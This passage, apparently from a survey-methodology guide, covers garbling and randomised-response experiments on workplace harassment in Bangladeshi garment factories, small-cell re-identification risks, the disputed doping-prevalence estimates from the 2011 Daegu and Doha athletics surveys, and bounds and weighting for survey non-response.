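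*Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (Chassang and Zehnder, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, explains these departures with a standard model of players who do not reason perfectly. In additional sessions, participants could learn from other people's experience, and their behaviour moved towards the theoretical prediction. Chassang and Zehnder conclude that organisations cannot systematically rely on randomised response.

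That conclusion is more convincing for a survey that an employer repeats every year than for one that outside researchers run once. Employees talk to each other, and after a few rounds they will know whether answering yes had consequences. In a first survey, many may follow the instructions, as the students did.

### The experiment in two garment factories

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, used hard garbling at a large Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer whose senior managers wanted to know how supervisors treated workers. There was reason to suspect that direct questions would miss many cases of harassment. In a separate survey of 1,500 garment workers, 20.1% said they had witnessed physical harassment, but only 1.1% said they had experienced it (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2024, slides titled *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*).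 As in the surveys of scientists, this gap does not by itself prove that victims stayed silent.

The researchers tried to recruit 3,578 workers at two plants and interviewed 2,245 of them (63%) by telephone. Most of the workers they did not interview never answered the phone, and 96% of those they reached agreed to take part. *Survey Design for Sensitive Information in Organizations*, the trial's registration, places the work between September and November 2021.

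Interviewers asked whether the worker's line supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. For each type they read out a list of specific acts, and the worker gave a single yes or no for the whole list. The researchers randomly varied three features of the interview:

- Hard garbling changed 20% of noes to yeses, and the interviewer explained this beforehand.
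- In some interviews, the interviewer first built rapport by chatting about family and hobbies.
- Some interviews left out the questions about the worker's production team and supervisor.

Hard garbling had by far the clearest effect. The table combines all the interviews that used each question format.

| Reported in the past year | Direct question | Hard garbling |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening behaviour | 8.7% | 13.5% |
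| Physical harassment | 1.9% | 5.7% |
| Sexual harassment | 2.8% | 7.7% |

Boudreau and colleagues' headline increases of 45%, 290% and 271% compare hard garbling with a group of workers who were asked directly, without extra rapport-building, and were also asked about their team. Only about six of those workers reported physical harassment and seven reported sexual harassment, so the percentages could easily have been different. The increases of 4 to 5 percentage points are a better guide. The 2023 paper departed from the registered plan by using a calculation that gave smaller standard errors. The 2024 slides use the planned method, and all three increases remain statistically significant.

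The other two changes, leaving out the team questions and building rapport, had no clear effect. Leaving out the team questions raised reports of physical harassment by about 3 points, which could be due to chance, and barely affected other reports. Rapport may have made women more willing to report and men less willing, perhaps because all the interviewers were women, but this evidence is also weak. Combining hard garbling with both changes seemed to work better than their separate effects would suggest, although the researchers could confirm this only for threats.

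Nobody knew how many workers had been harassed by supervisors, so the higher figures could include false reports. Boudreau and colleagues assume that workers did not invent harassment, which is plausible given the stigma. They also checked whether confusion could explain the result. About 9% of workers in the garbling group got at least one of two comprehension questions wrong. When the researchers counted all these workers as having answered no, the increases shrank to between 3.6 and 3.8 points.

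The garbling itself may not be what persuaded people, because the interviewer's explanation also included assurances, missing from the script for direct questions, that reporting was safe and answers were fully protected. But everyone was also asked directly whether their supervisor had obstructed a request for leave, and the garbling group was no more likely to say yes. General reassurance should have raised those answers too. Boudreau and colleagues still do not consider the question settled, and suggest giving another group the same assurances while changing only one answer in a hundred.

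Judging by the latest version of the paper, the experiment has not yet been published in a journal. Gonzalez-Torres, Boudreau and colleagues (2025) presented the same main results at a conference in August 2025, where the programme listed the paper as unpublished.

### What the protection costs

Boudreau, González-Torres and colleagues (2023) explain in *Secure Survey Design as a Tool for Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* that each measure has drawbacks. Building rapport takes interview time and extra training. Garbling limits what an employer can fairly do about a particular report, because some reports are artificial. The employer might send a supervisor to a training course or review his work more thoroughly, but would need to investigate further before firing him. This limit hardly matters if the survey is only meant to estimate prevalence, and it may reassure employees who fear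 that their answers will get a colleague dismissed.

Researchers need team identifiers to tell whether a few supervisors are responsible for most of the harassment. Using them, Boudreau and colleagues estimated that 40% of teams had at least one worker who reported sexual harassment, and that only 8% of those teams had a second. They describe the victims as isolated, but these figures come from about seven workers per team, and the teams averaged 53 members. At a rate of 7.7%, a team of 53 would contain about four victims, so a worker who was the only victim among those seven may well have had teammates who were also harassed.

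Hard garbling also depends on careful work by the survey staff. Interviewers entered answers using codes that the researchers had assigned in advance. One interviewer did not follow the procedure, so the researchers had to discard all 101 of that person's interviews.

The benefits may not last, either. According to the 2024 slides, managers could respond to garbling with harsher retaliation, and workers could start accusing supervisors who had behaved well. If a survey asked about respondents' own violations, the software would also record some innocent employees as having confessed. Unlike with dice, employees who dislike this cannot refuse to give a false yes, but they can decline to take part. Garbling did not make the factory workers break off the interview, though for them a false yes was a complaint about somebody else.

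### Re-identification through small groups

Suppose 40 employees in two teams answer a direct question about whether they skipped a required check. They don't give their names. The employer receives this table, in which "1 of 9" means that one of nine people said yes.

| Team and grade | Under two years at the company | Two years or more |
|---|---|---|
| Team A, junior | 1 of 9 | 1 of 6 |
| Team A, senior | 1 of 1 | 1 of 4 |
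| Team B, junior | 1 of 8 | 0 of 7 |
| Team B, senior | 2 of 2 | 0 of 3 |

Anyone who knows the staff can identify the one recent senior recruit in team A and see that this person admitted skipping a check. The two in team B are equally exposed because both admitted it too, and a larger group would be just as exposed if everyone in it gave the same answer.

Researchers usually suppress small cells, leaving out the result for any group below a minimum size. With a minimum of two people, only one cell disappears, and an employer who knows the overall total can recover it by subtraction. If 7 of all 40 employees said yes, and the visible cells contain 6 yeses from 39 people, the person in the suppressed cell must have said yes.

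With a minimum of five, all four senior cells disappear, and nobody can work out any of them from the overall total. But the visible cells contain only 3 yeses from 30 people, a rate of 10%, while the rate among all respondents is 17.5%. Suppression has the same effect here as leaving the senior staff off the list. A quarter of the respondents are missing and their rate is 40%, so the coverage bias formula gives an error of −7.5 points. Small groups often consist of senior or specialised staff, who may have unusual opportunities to break a rule, so there is no reason to expect the error to be negligible.

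The researcher can avoid this bias by calculating the overall rate from all the answers before suppressing anything. Merging groups also helps. Reporting separate results for team A (4 of 20) and team B (3 of 20) identifies nobody and uses every answer. But if the survey is repeated and team A's result changes from 4 of 20 to 3 of 19 after one person leaves, the manager will have a fair idea of what that person said.

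Hard garbling offers some protection even in a cell of one. If the software changed a fifth of the no answers to yes, and 17.5% of staff really said yes, a stored yes from the senior recruit in team A would have about a 51% chance of being genuine. That creates doubt, but perhaps not enough to reassure somebody whose job is at stake.

Suppression and merging protect people only from readers of the published results. If the employer can obtain the underlying file, it is safest never to record team, grade and length of service. But then the researcher can't compare respondents with the staff list or adjust for length of service. Employees may not feel much safer either. In the factories, dropping the team questions made little difference, perhaps partly because the researchers had got the workers' telephone numbers from the personnel department.

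### What remains exposed

Taking part can look suspicious, particularly if everyone knows the survey is about violations and few people respond. Inviting all staff at least ensures that an invitation reveals nothing. It also helps to place the sensitive questions within a longer survey about working conditions, as the factory researchers did, and to let people submit the form with those questions blank. The employer should not receive a list of who replied.

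Free-text answers are harder to protect than yes-or-no answers. Software can change a no to a yes, but it cannot disguise an account of an incident that only two people saw. Familiar phrasing may also identify the writer. The researcher can keep the original text from the employer and report only how many answers mention each kind of problem, but this loses the detail that makes free-text answers useful.

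An employer that manages its staff's laptops may be able to log the websites they visit or record what they type. Garbling doesn't prevent this, because the survey software changes the answer only after the employee has entered it. Staff should therefore be able to respond from a personal device, away from the company's network and email. The factory interviewers phoned workers outside working hours and let them choose a time when they could talk in private. The interviewers still heard every genuine answer, and they followed a script that told workers this.

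## Checking the answers: what the doping surveys show

The researchers in the Bangladeshi factories had no second measure of harassment to check the workers' answers against. Those who surveyed athletes about doping at two events in 2011 used two question formats, and could compare the answers with each other and with laboratory tests of some competitors. The results differed widely, and researchers still dispute which to believe.

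### The surveys in Daegu and Doha

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) set up a working group in 2011 to develop a way to measure doping. The group tried the unrelated question model and the single sample count at the World Championships in Athletics in Daegu, South Korea, and then at the Pan-Arab Games in Doha, Qatar.

Nearly all of the 1,841 athletes registered for the championships lived in an athletes' village and ate in its cafeteria. Six data collectors, who spoke ten languages between them, went round the village with tablet computers. They approached 1,290 athletes, and 1,203 (93.3%) took part. The survey's online *Appendix* (2017) explains that the collectors punched a hole in the identity tag of everyone they approached, so that nobody answered twice.

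Each athlete chose one of 21 languages and thought of a person whose birthday they knew. Depending on that birthday, about a third answered a harmless question, and the rest were asked whether they had "knowingly violated anti-doping regulations" in the past 12 months by using a prohibited substance or method. An estimated 43.6% of athletes had done so, with a 95% confidence interval of 39.4% to 47.9%.

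In Doha, where 3,346 athletes had accreditation, each participant answered in only one of the two formats. Of the 1,030 athletes approached for the unrelated question model, 965 agreed, and the estimate for doping was 57.1% (52.4% to 61.8%). Using the same format, the researchers estimated that 70.1% of athletes had taken herbal, mineral or vitamin supplements. Laboratory tests were positive for 2 of the 440 athletes tested in Daegu (0.5%) and 24 of the 670 tested in Doha (3.6%).

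Refusals can't have distorted the Daegu estimate much. If all 87 athletes who refused had doped, the rate among everyone approached would have been 47.4%, and if none of them had, it would have been 40.7%. The collectors never reached the other 551 registered athletes, for lack of staff and tablets. To avoid frightening people, the researchers did not ask for age, sex or country, so they could compare participants with the full list only by the language each participant chose. Japanese speakers made up 2.7% of participants, and Japan's team made up 2.7% of the athletes. Mandarin speakers made up 2.2% of participants, and the two Chinese teams made up 3.3% of the athletes. In Doha, the researchers compared participants with all athletes by sport instead. Track and field athletes were overrepresented, at 14.8% of participants but 9.2% of all athletes.

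The results took nearly six years to appear in a journal. *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* attributes the delay to negotiations over who had the authority to publish. These were first between WADA, which funded the work, and the International Association of Athletics Federations (IAAF), which allowed the survey at its championships, and then between the IAAF and the researchers. Some results leaked to the New York Times in 2013, and a committee of the British Parliament published a draft of the paper in 2015. The IAAF approved the paper's submission in late 2016. The researchers state that neither organisation restricted their access to the data or their analysis. Even so, a survey that depends on an institution's permission may need a written agreement about publication before it begins.

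### The fastest athletes

The tablets recorded how long each athlete took to answer, about 20 seconds on average. Those who answered fastest said yes far more often than the others, so the researchers recalculated the estimates without them.

| Share of fastest athletes removed | Daegu | Doha |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.6% | 57.1% |
| 10% | 37.8% | 52.7% |
| 20% | 34.1% | 49.6% |
| 30% | 31.4% | 49.1% |
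| 40% | 30.5% | 47.3% |
| 50% | 29.9% | 45.2% |

The researchers concluded that at least 30% of the athletes in Daegu and 45% of those in Doha had doped. They suspect that some athletes did not read the question. Everyone had to tap "yes" on two earlier screens to reach it, and a person in a hurry may have kept tapping.

The published percentages support this explanation. They imply that about 81% of the tenth of athletes who answered fastest in Daegu said yes, compared with 62% of the next tenth, 52% of the third and 38% of everyone else. Even if every athlete had doped, only 84% should have said yes, because half of those who got the harmless question should have said no. Taken literally, the answers of the fastest tenth would mean that 96% of them had doped. Random tapping would have produced only 50% yes answers. If about 13% of all the athletes in Daegu had tapped yes without reading,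 that would account for the whole drop from 43.6% to 31.4%.

However, removing fast answers does not guarantee a lower limit, because it does not remove people who spent a long time on the instructions, failed to understand them and then guessed.

### What random answers and denials do to the estimate

Suppose that a share r of the athletes answer yes or no at random, and everyone else follows the instructions. If π is the true prevalence and p the chance of getting the doping question, the expected share of yeses is

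λ = r/2 + (1 − r) × [pπ + (1 − p)/2]

The researcher subtracts (1 − p)/2, the yeses expected from the harmless question, and divides by p. This gives

expected estimate = (1 − r) × π + r/2

The estimate is therefore a weighted average of the true prevalence and 50%, whatever the value of p. If 20% of athletes answer at random, a true prevalence of 43.6% produces an estimate of 44.9%, but a true prevalence of 2% produces 11.6%, nearly six times the true figure.

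Denial lowers the estimate. If a share d of the dopers who get the doping question falsely say no, the expected estimate is (1 − d) × π. The table shows the effect of several kinds of wrong answer at a low and a high prevalence, with p at 67.1% as in the athletics surveys.

| What people do | Estimate if 2% doped | Estimate if 43.6% doped |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows the instructions | 2.0% | 43.6% |
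| 20% of all athletes answer at random | 11.6% | 44.9% |
| 20% of all athletes always say yes | 26.5% | 59.8% |
| 20% of all athletes always say no | −3.3% | 30.0% |
| 20% of dopers deny doping when they get that question | 1.6% | 34.9% |

The *Appendix* considers these and other possibilities and concludes that the surveys probably underestimated doping. Its argument about random answers is convincing for the headline figures. If only 10% of the athletes in Daegu had doped, 84% of all participants would have had to answer at random to produce an estimate of 43.6%. In Doha, random answers can only have lowered the estimate, because it was above 50%.

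The argument is weaker for the lower limit of about 30%, which is further from 50%. If 30% of the athletes who remained after fast answers were removed had guessed, an estimate of 31.4% would correspond to a true prevalence of 23.4%. The *Appendix* tests the effect of guessing only on the estimates for all participants, where it makes little difference.

Some athletes may have avoided the doping question without lying, by switching to a person whose birthday gave them the harmless question instead. If only dopers did this, the estimate would be too low, because half of those who switched would then say no. If dopers and other athletes switched equally often, it would have the same effect as random answers. The researchers argue that athletes who had not doped had no reason to switch. But some of them may have resented being asked about doping or worried that their answer could be traced,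 so both groups may have switched.

The birthdays themselves may also have caused error. Petróczi and colleagues point out that in some countries many births go unrecorded, and officials may enter 1 January when the true date is unknown. An athlete who thought of someone with that official birthday would get the harmless question, because the date falls in the first ten days of a month, and would answer yes, because it falls in the first half of the year. This has the same effect as tapping yes automatically. But about 22% of the athletes in Daegu would have had to think of such a person to raise the estimate from 21.2%, the result of the single sample count, to 43.6%. Kenya and Ethiopia, which sent the largest African teams, together accounted for only 4.4% of registered athletes. Placeholder birthdays may therefore have inflated the estimate somewhat, but they are unlikely to have doubled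 it.

### The single sample count and its built-in check

In Daegu, the same athletes also answered in the single sample count format, with the order of the formats randomized. They read four harmless statements about birthdays, each true for about half of people, and one about doping. They reported how many were true by choosing "0 or 5", "1", "2", "3" or "4". The first option combined two answers so that no doper had to confess by answering "5".

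This combined option also shows whether people followed the instructions. The count is 0 or 5 only if all four harmless statements are false for an athlete who has not doped, or all four are true for a doper. Either case has a one in 16 chance, so 6.25% of athletes should choose "0 or 5" however many have doped. In Daegu, 154 of 1,203 did so, or 12.8%, about twice the expected number.

A similar check works for the other answers. Each harmless statement has an even chance of being true, so if everyone answers honestly, each result must lie between the figure for a group with no dopers and the figure for a group of only dopers.

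| Answer | Expected if nobody doped | Expected if everybody doped | Daegu | Doha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 6.25% | 6.25% | 12.8% | 8.1% |
| 1 | 25% | 6.25% | 27.7% | 28.7% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 25% | 35.4% | 32.3% |
| 3 | 25% | 37.5% | 15.4% | 22.2% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 25% | 8.7% | 8.7% |

At least a quarter of athletes should have answered "3", but only 15.4% did in Daegu. Many evidently gave a number that was too low. Researchers call it instruction non-compliance when people don't answer an indirect question as instructed, whether through haste, confusion or self-protection.

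Part of the shortfall in Daegu may have come from official birthdays of 1 January rather than the athletes' behaviour. Two of the harmless statements concerned the chosen person's birthday and two the athlete's own, and all four were about births in July to December or in even-numbered months. A 1 January birthday therefore makes two of them false, or all four if both people have it. In Doha, all four statements concerned the chosen person, and two are true for that date, which may help explain why the excess of "0 or 5" answers was smaller there.

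### One set of answers, several estimates

The usual formula did not work because so many people gave low numbers. The average count in Daegu was 1.80, treating "0 or 5" as zero, but the harmless statements alone should have brought it to 2. Subtracting 2 gives a prevalence of −20%. Partly because of impossible results like this, the researchers left out the single sample count estimates when they published the others in 2017, and reported only how many athletes had chosen each answer for that method.

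In 2022, Petróczi and colleagues published new estimates that allowed for non-compliance. They fitted several models to the answers, each with a different assumption about what non-compliant athletes do. Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues (2023), in *Corrigendum*, corrected one of the results for Daegu, where the estimates were as follows:

| Assumption about athletes who ignore the instructions | Estimated doping | Estimated non-compliance |
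|---|---|---|
| There are none | 1.3% | 0% |
| They choose any answer at random | 0% | 30.3% |
| They all choose "0 or 5" | 1.3% | 7.0% |
| They choose at random among "0 or 5", "1" and "2" | 21.2% | 31.9% |
| They choose at random between "3" and "4" | 1.3% | 0% |

They preferred the fourth assumption because it fitted the answers best and because low numbers seem a safe choice for someone who does not want to look guilty. It gave their estimate for Daegu of 21.2%, give or take 8.7 percentage points. However, the estimate depends on this one assumption about how evasive or careless people behave, and every other assumption they tried gave a figure close to zero.

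For Doha, the best-fitting model assumed completely random answers and put doping at zero. Petróczi and colleagues rejected it because they thought it unlikely that nobody had doped, and instead chose the model they had used for Daegu, which gave 10.6%. That judgement is sensible, but the estimate therefore depends on it as well as on the survey answers.

They also considered whether dopers might ignore the instructions more often than others. Models that allowed for this fitted no better, and pairs of different solutions fitted equally well, so the answers could not show which solution was right. In their illustration, the doping estimate changed only from about 21% to 23%.

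### The case for caution

Petróczi and colleagues do not claim that 21.2% and 10.6% are the true rates. They compare the two formats to two watches that show different times, leaving the owner unable to tell which is wrong. In Daegu, the same athletes answered both formats, so differences between people can't explain why one estimate is twice the other. In Doha, the collectors' tablets assigned athletes to the formats to keep the two groups similar in size, and the gap was even wider.

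Their main argument against the higher figures is that the unrelated question model cannot measure non-compliance from one set of answers. They say that if nearly a third of the athletes in Daegu ignored the instructions in one format, many probably did so in the other. Respondents also chose which birthday to use, which let them avoid the doping question. Respondents in the survey of British and Irish sports club members had the same choice, and that survey's unrelated question estimate was also far higher than its single sample count estimate.

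The higher figures also look unusual beside other surveys. Petróczi and colleagues found that most estimates for elite athletes from indirect questions were between 0% and 25%. This comparison is limited evidence, because those surveys covered different sports and levels of competition, and some let people lower the estimate by refusing to say yes.

For Daegu, the two results are less contradictory than they first appear. With fast answers removed, the unrelated-question estimate is 31.4%, and moderate guessing among the remaining athletes would bring the true figure into the single sample count's range of 12.5% to 30.0%. The same adjustments do not reconcile the results for Doha. The estimate there was still 49.1% with the fastest 30% removed, and random answers barely affect a figure so close to 50%.

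### The reply and the supplement question

*Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes* (Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues, 2023) is a reply defending the unrelated question model. Its best evidence comes from the question about supplements. The unrelated-question estimate of 70.1% agrees with a review of other studies, which found average supplement use of 69% among male elite athletes and 71% among female ones. The single sample count, with the same model that produced the doping estimates, gave 8.57%, which taken at face value would mean that more athletes in Doha had doped than had taken supplements.

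Petróczi and colleagues had suggested that athletes might have misunderstood the question, or that its list of herbal, mineral and vitamin products left out other supplements. Neither explanation is persuasive, because the unrelated-question format named the same products. Petróczi and colleagues also examined 653 forms from athletes selected for drug tests. About 37% of these athletes reported taking supplements, vitamins or herbal preparations in the few days before the test, so use over a whole year must have been well above 8.57%.

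Ulrich and colleagues blame undercounting. Athletes could not tick the true statements as they went along, so they had to keep a running total in their heads and enter it on another screen. If they missed a quarter of the true harmless statements, the average count would fall by 0.5, enough to cancel out the increase from a doping rate of 50%.

Ulrich and colleagues fitted a model in which athletes count each true harmless statement with a certain probability. They estimated this probability at 73% in Daegu and 80% in Doha. The corresponding doping estimates were 36.7% and 39.9%, and the supplement estimate was 55.3%. They treat these three figures as lower limits because athletes may also have left out the doping or supplement statement. If athletes counted it only 75% of the time, the figures would rise to 48.9%, 53.2% and about 73%.

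To show how misleading a well-fitting model can be, they also calculated the answers that 1,000 imaginary athletes would give if 55% had doped and each counted three quarters of the true statements. The model that Petróczi and colleagues preferred fitted these answers closely but estimated that only 11.2% had doped.

This example shows that the low estimates could be badly wrong, but it doesn't show that the high ones are right. The undercounting model fitted the answers better in Doha, while the other model fitted better in Daegu. Ulrich and colleagues measured how poorly each model fitted the answers, using a statistic that should usually stay below about 6 if the model is correct. In Daegu it was 35.0 for their own model and 20.6 for the other, so neither describes the athletes' behaviour well.

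The supplement question is also a limited test of the unrelated question model. Few athletes have a reason to hide their vitamins, so the answers don't show whether dopers were honest. The estimate would also change little if some participants answered at random. If 70% of athletes took supplements and 20% of participants guessed, the estimate would still be 66%, within the range of other studies. A question about something that almost nobody had done would have been a better test of guessing, because the same amount of it would have raised the estimate from about zero to 10%.

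Ulrich and colleagues also object that the case against their format relies on experience with forced response. The unrelated question model never requires a false yes to the sensitive question, so an innocent athlete has less reason to disobey the instructions. This is a fair point about deliberate evasion, but people can still misread them or tap without reading, as the athletes who answered fastest in Daegu seem to have done.

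They also correct a later paper on Dutch athletes, which said that the 43.6% and 57.1% fell to 21.2% and 10.6% after a re-analysis. The lower figures came from the surveyed athletes' responses to the other format, not from a re-analysis of the unrelated-question answers.

### Blood profiles and positive tests

Blood tests provide a measure of doping that does not depend on honest answers. Anti-doping organisations keep an Athlete Biological Passport for many competitors, a record of blood values that doping tends to disturb. Researchers can use these values to estimate what share of a group has manipulated their blood, even if they can't prove that any individual did. Petróczi and colleagues cite an estimate of 18% for 569 endurance athletes at the 2011 championships in Daegu (95% confidence interval 14% to 22%). The estimate for 653 endurance athletes at the next championships, in Moscow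 in 2013, was 15% (12% to 19%).

Petróczi and colleagues note that the 18% blood estimate agrees well with their survey estimate of 21.2%. However, the blood estimate covers one kind of doping among endurance athletes, while the survey covers every prohibited substance and method among all athletes, so the similarity is not strong evidence for either estimate. *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports*, a review of blood doping, notes that the survey answers cannot show how much of the doping was of any particular kind.

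The blood profiles are more useful for setting a lower limit on doping. If 18% of the 569 endurance athletes had manipulated their blood, they would number about 102, or 5.6% of the 1,841 athletes registered for the championships. The full total would also include anyone who had used steroids without manipulating their blood, and sprinters and throwers who had doped in any way. The lower limit is compatible with both 21.2% and 43.6%, so it does not settle the dispute, but it suggests that the championships' drug tests, 0.5% of which were positive, missed most of the doping.

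Positive tests and survey answers also cover different periods. A test at a championship can find only what is still detectable that day, while the survey asked about the past 12 months. An athlete who stopped taking a drug in spring could truthfully report doping and still test negative in August. So part of the gap between 0.5% and the survey estimates would remain even if the laboratories detected every substance present.

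Petróczi and colleagues describe a German study that compared official doping tests with direct and indirect survey questions. About 0.8% of the official tests on German athletes were positive, and 0.2% of the athletes in the study admitted doping when asked directly. The indirect estimate was 6.8%. Random answers could explain the gap between the two survey results, but both formats gave 7% when the researchers asked about illegal drugs. If 13% of people had answered at random, enough to raise 0.2% to about 6.8%, the indirect estimate for illegal drugs should have been nearly 13%. The comparison suggests that the indirect format made some dopers more honest, although sampling error could account for much of the difference.

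### Pooling the surveys

Combining many surveys reduces sampling error, but not errors the surveys share. *Doping prevalence in competitive sport*, by Gleaves, Petróczi and colleagues, reviewed 105 studies from 1975 to 2019. The prevalence figures ranged from 0% to 73%, although most were below 5%. The researchers rated only 20 of the studies as high-quality evidence of prevalence, and they did not calculate an average because the studies' methods and definitions differed so much. Most of the 105 studies relied on athletes' own reports, which probably understate doping when researchers ask directly, as the team behind the American survey also acknowledged.

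Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues (2026), in *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models*, did pool results, but only from surveys with indirect questions. Their analysis covered 34 studies with more than 43,000 athletes. Petróczi, Sagoe and colleagues (2026), in *Charting the Scientific Landscape of Indirect Estimation Models in Doping Prevalence Research*, report the main results:

| Group | Ever doped | Doped in the past year |
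|---|---|---|
| Competitive athletes | 22.5% | 14.3% |
| Recreational athletes | 17.2% | 10.3% |

The studies behind these averages differ widely. Sagoe and colleagues found that lifetime prevalence among competitive athletes was 22.6% in surveys covering several sports but 12.7% in surveys of a single sport. For recreational athletes in single-sport surveys, the past-year figure was 15.5%. It seems unlikely that a larger share of recreational athletes doped in one year than of competitive athletes in their whole careers, so the difference more likely reflects which sports and question formats the studies used.

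Few studies measured non-compliance, but in those that did, it averaged nearly 29%. If that many athletes answered at random under the unrelated question model, a survey of athletes who had never doped would produce an estimate of 14.5%, slightly above the pooled past-year rate of 14.3% for competitive athletes. That does not mean the real rate is zero. Several of the pooled studies used forced response, where non-compliance often means saying no when the instructions require a yes, which lowers the estimate unless researchers correct for it. Without knowing what the non-compliant athletes did, nobody can say whether 14.3% is too high or too low.

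Petróczi and colleagues therefore recommend treating such figures as "bounded indicators rather than definitive rates". They think an estimate can show whether doping is plausibly more than negligible, or whether it changes over time within the same population, but cannot support a precise threshold, such as a rule that a sport must act once prevalence exceeds 10%. Comparisons over time need care because a change in the number of careless answers could look like a change in doping, especially where doping is rare.

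### What remains in dispute

The evidence from the 2011 championships is strong enough to reject the idea that doping was about as rare as positive tests. The blood profiles point to a rate several times higher, and they don't depend on athletes' memory or honesty. A later analysis of the unrelated-question answers, which Petróczi and colleagues mention, tested only whether doping exceeded 10% and concluded that it did. About 29% of the athletes in Daegu would have had to tap yes automatically for a true rate of 10% to produce the estimate of 43.6%. That is more than twice the share needed to explain the surplus among the fastest. Several errors together could still have inflated the estimate that much, but their combined effect would have to be large.

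The actual rate of doping remains uncertain. For Daegu, any estimate between about 20% and 45% is defensible, depending on how one treats careless and evasive answers. The range for Doha is much wider, and the single sample count deserves less weight there because it gave an implausible result for supplements. It is also unclear which event had more doping. The unrelated question model and the positive tests suggest Doha, while the single sample count suggests Daegu, though its margins of error for the two events overlap.

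Petróczi and colleagues propose a test that could decide between the formats. Researchers would take hair samples from perhaps 500 athletes and survey them about a drug that laboratories can detect in hair, such as anabolic steroids, asking about the same period the hair covers. They would compare only group totals, so nobody would need to link a sample to a person's answers. Hair tests can miss some use, so the comparison would be imperfect, but it would show which format came closer. Every athlete would have to provide both a sample and an answer, because if dopers could refuse, the volunteers would look cleaner than the sport as a whole.

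## Correcting for the insiders the survey missed

Even a careful survey misses some insiders, because they are not on the list or do not reply. Before correcting for them, a researcher can work out how much they could change the result.

### Limits that assume nothing about the missing

The economist Charles Manski described the calculation in 1989, and Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, apply it to election polls. Let r be the share of the target population who answered, and y the share of those people who said yes. The true share then lies between

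r × y and r × y + (1 − r)

The lower limit applies if all the missing insiders would have said no, and the upper limit applies if they would all have said yes. The difference between the two limits is the share of insiders who are missing.

In the earlier example, the company has 800 current and 400 former staff, and the researcher wants to know what share of the 1,200 witnessed a violation. If all the current staff reply and 10% say yes, there are 80 known witnesses, and the true share is between 6.7% (80 of 1,200) and 40% (480 of 1,200). If only 320 current staff reply and 32 say yes, the rate among replies is still 10%, but the true share could be anywhere from 2.7% to 76%.

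These limits are calculated as if every answer were true. If some witnesses deny what they saw but nobody invents a violation, the lower limit still holds, but the upper limit is too low. Suppose all 800 current staff reply and 80 say yes, but half of the witnesses among them say no. Current staff then include 160 witnesses, and the upper limit rises from 40% to 46.7%.

If the researcher explicitly assumes that former staff witnessed violations at least as often as current staff, the first range narrows considerably, to between 10% and 40%. The same assumption helps much less when only 320 people reply. Most of the current staff are then missing too, so the range is still 4% to 76%. To narrow it further, the researcher would also have to assume something about the current staff who didn't reply. If between 5% and 25% of all 880 missing people had witnessed a violation, the figure for the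 whole company would be between 6.3% and 21%.

Dominitz and Manski show how much can depend on such assumptions. For a New York Times poll in the summer of 2024, interviewers called more than 113,000 voters and got answers from 1,532, a response rate of 1.4%. Among those who chose one of the two main candidates, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. With no assumption about the other voters, Dominitz and Manski put his support at 50.1%, give or take 49.3 points. They then assumed that his support was between 0 and 10 points lower among non-respondents than among respondents. This narrowed the margin to 5.1 points and lowered the estimate to 49.5%, which put Trump slightly behind.

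When nothing is known about the people a survey missed, they recommend reporting the middle of the range, which minimizes the largest possible error. That is reasonable for an election with two candidates. But for the company with 320 replies, the middle is 39%, a strange estimate for a violation that only one respondent in ten had seen, so the limits of the range are more useful here than the midpoint.

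Statisticians have long known about such limits but seldom publish them. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), Cochran used them in 1953 for surveys with missing data, then abandoned them because they were often very conservative. Their width still shows how much of a more precise estimate comes from the researcher's assumptions.

### Weighting current and former staff by their true numbers

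If the researcher can reach former staff too, the two groups should be separate samples, because they will probably reply at different rates. Suppose everyone gets an invitation, and 480 current and 120 former staff reply. Of these, 48 current staff (10%) and 30 former staff (25%) witnessed a violation. Pooling the replies gives 78 of 600, or 13%. But former staff are a third of the target population and only a fifth of the respondents, so the researcher should weight each group's rate by its true size:

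estimate = (800/1,200) × 10% + (400/1,200) × 25% = 15%

The same weights let the researcher interview disproportionately many former staff, for instance to get a reliable separate estimate for them.

The researcher needs to know the number of former staff, which a company may not disclose. If there were 300, the correct figure would be 14.1%, and if there were 600, it would be 16.4%. An outsider guessing the number from public professional profiles can publish the estimate for several plausible totals.

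Both groups must also answer about the same period. If current staff describe the past 12 months while former staff describe their whole time at the company, the weighted average has no clear meaning. A better survey names fixed dates and counts only people who worked there between them. Suppose the 400 former staff left over three years, 100 of them in the past 12 months. A question about the past three years concerns all 1,200 current and former staff, but one about the past 12 months concerns only 900 of them. The former-staff rate then gets a weight of one ninth instead of one third and must come from the 100 recent leavers alone.

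### When weighting for non-response fails

Researchers often also use weights within a group to correct for people who did not reply. Suppose 200 of the 800 current staff work in testing, where 25% witnessed a violation, and 600 work elsewhere, where 5% did. That makes 80 witnesses, or 10% of the staff. If 40% of the testers and 80% of the others reply, the survey gets 44 yeses from 560 people, or 7.9%. Weighting the testers' 25% by one quarter and the others' 5% by three quarters, their true shares of the staff, gives the correct 10%.

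The weighting works because witnesses and their colleagues in the same department were equally likely to reply. If instead 40% of the witnesses in each department reply, compared with 80% of everyone else, the survey gets 32 yeses from 608 people, or 5.3%. The same weights raise this to only 5.5%, because witnesses are underrepresented in every department, and comparing the replies with the staff list cannot reveal that.

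Manski (2016), in *Credible interval estimates for official statistics with survey nonresponse*, describes weighting as standard practice for dealing with non-response. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024) calls the simplest version of the assumption behind weighting, that people fail to reply at random, implausible for voluntary surveys. This assumption is especially doubtful when the survey asks about something people have reason to hide. Dominitz and Manski also cite earlier work showing that weighting can increase the bias when nobody knows why people did not reply.

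The researcher can still narrow the limits by showing that some of the missing people could not have seen a violation. In the survey with 320 replies, suppose 200 of the 880 missing people had jobs that never brought them near a test. If they could not have witnessed a violation, the upper limit falls from 76% to 59%. The researcher has to justify that assumption from knowledge of the company, because the survey answers provide no evidence for it.

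### Following up a random sample of the silent

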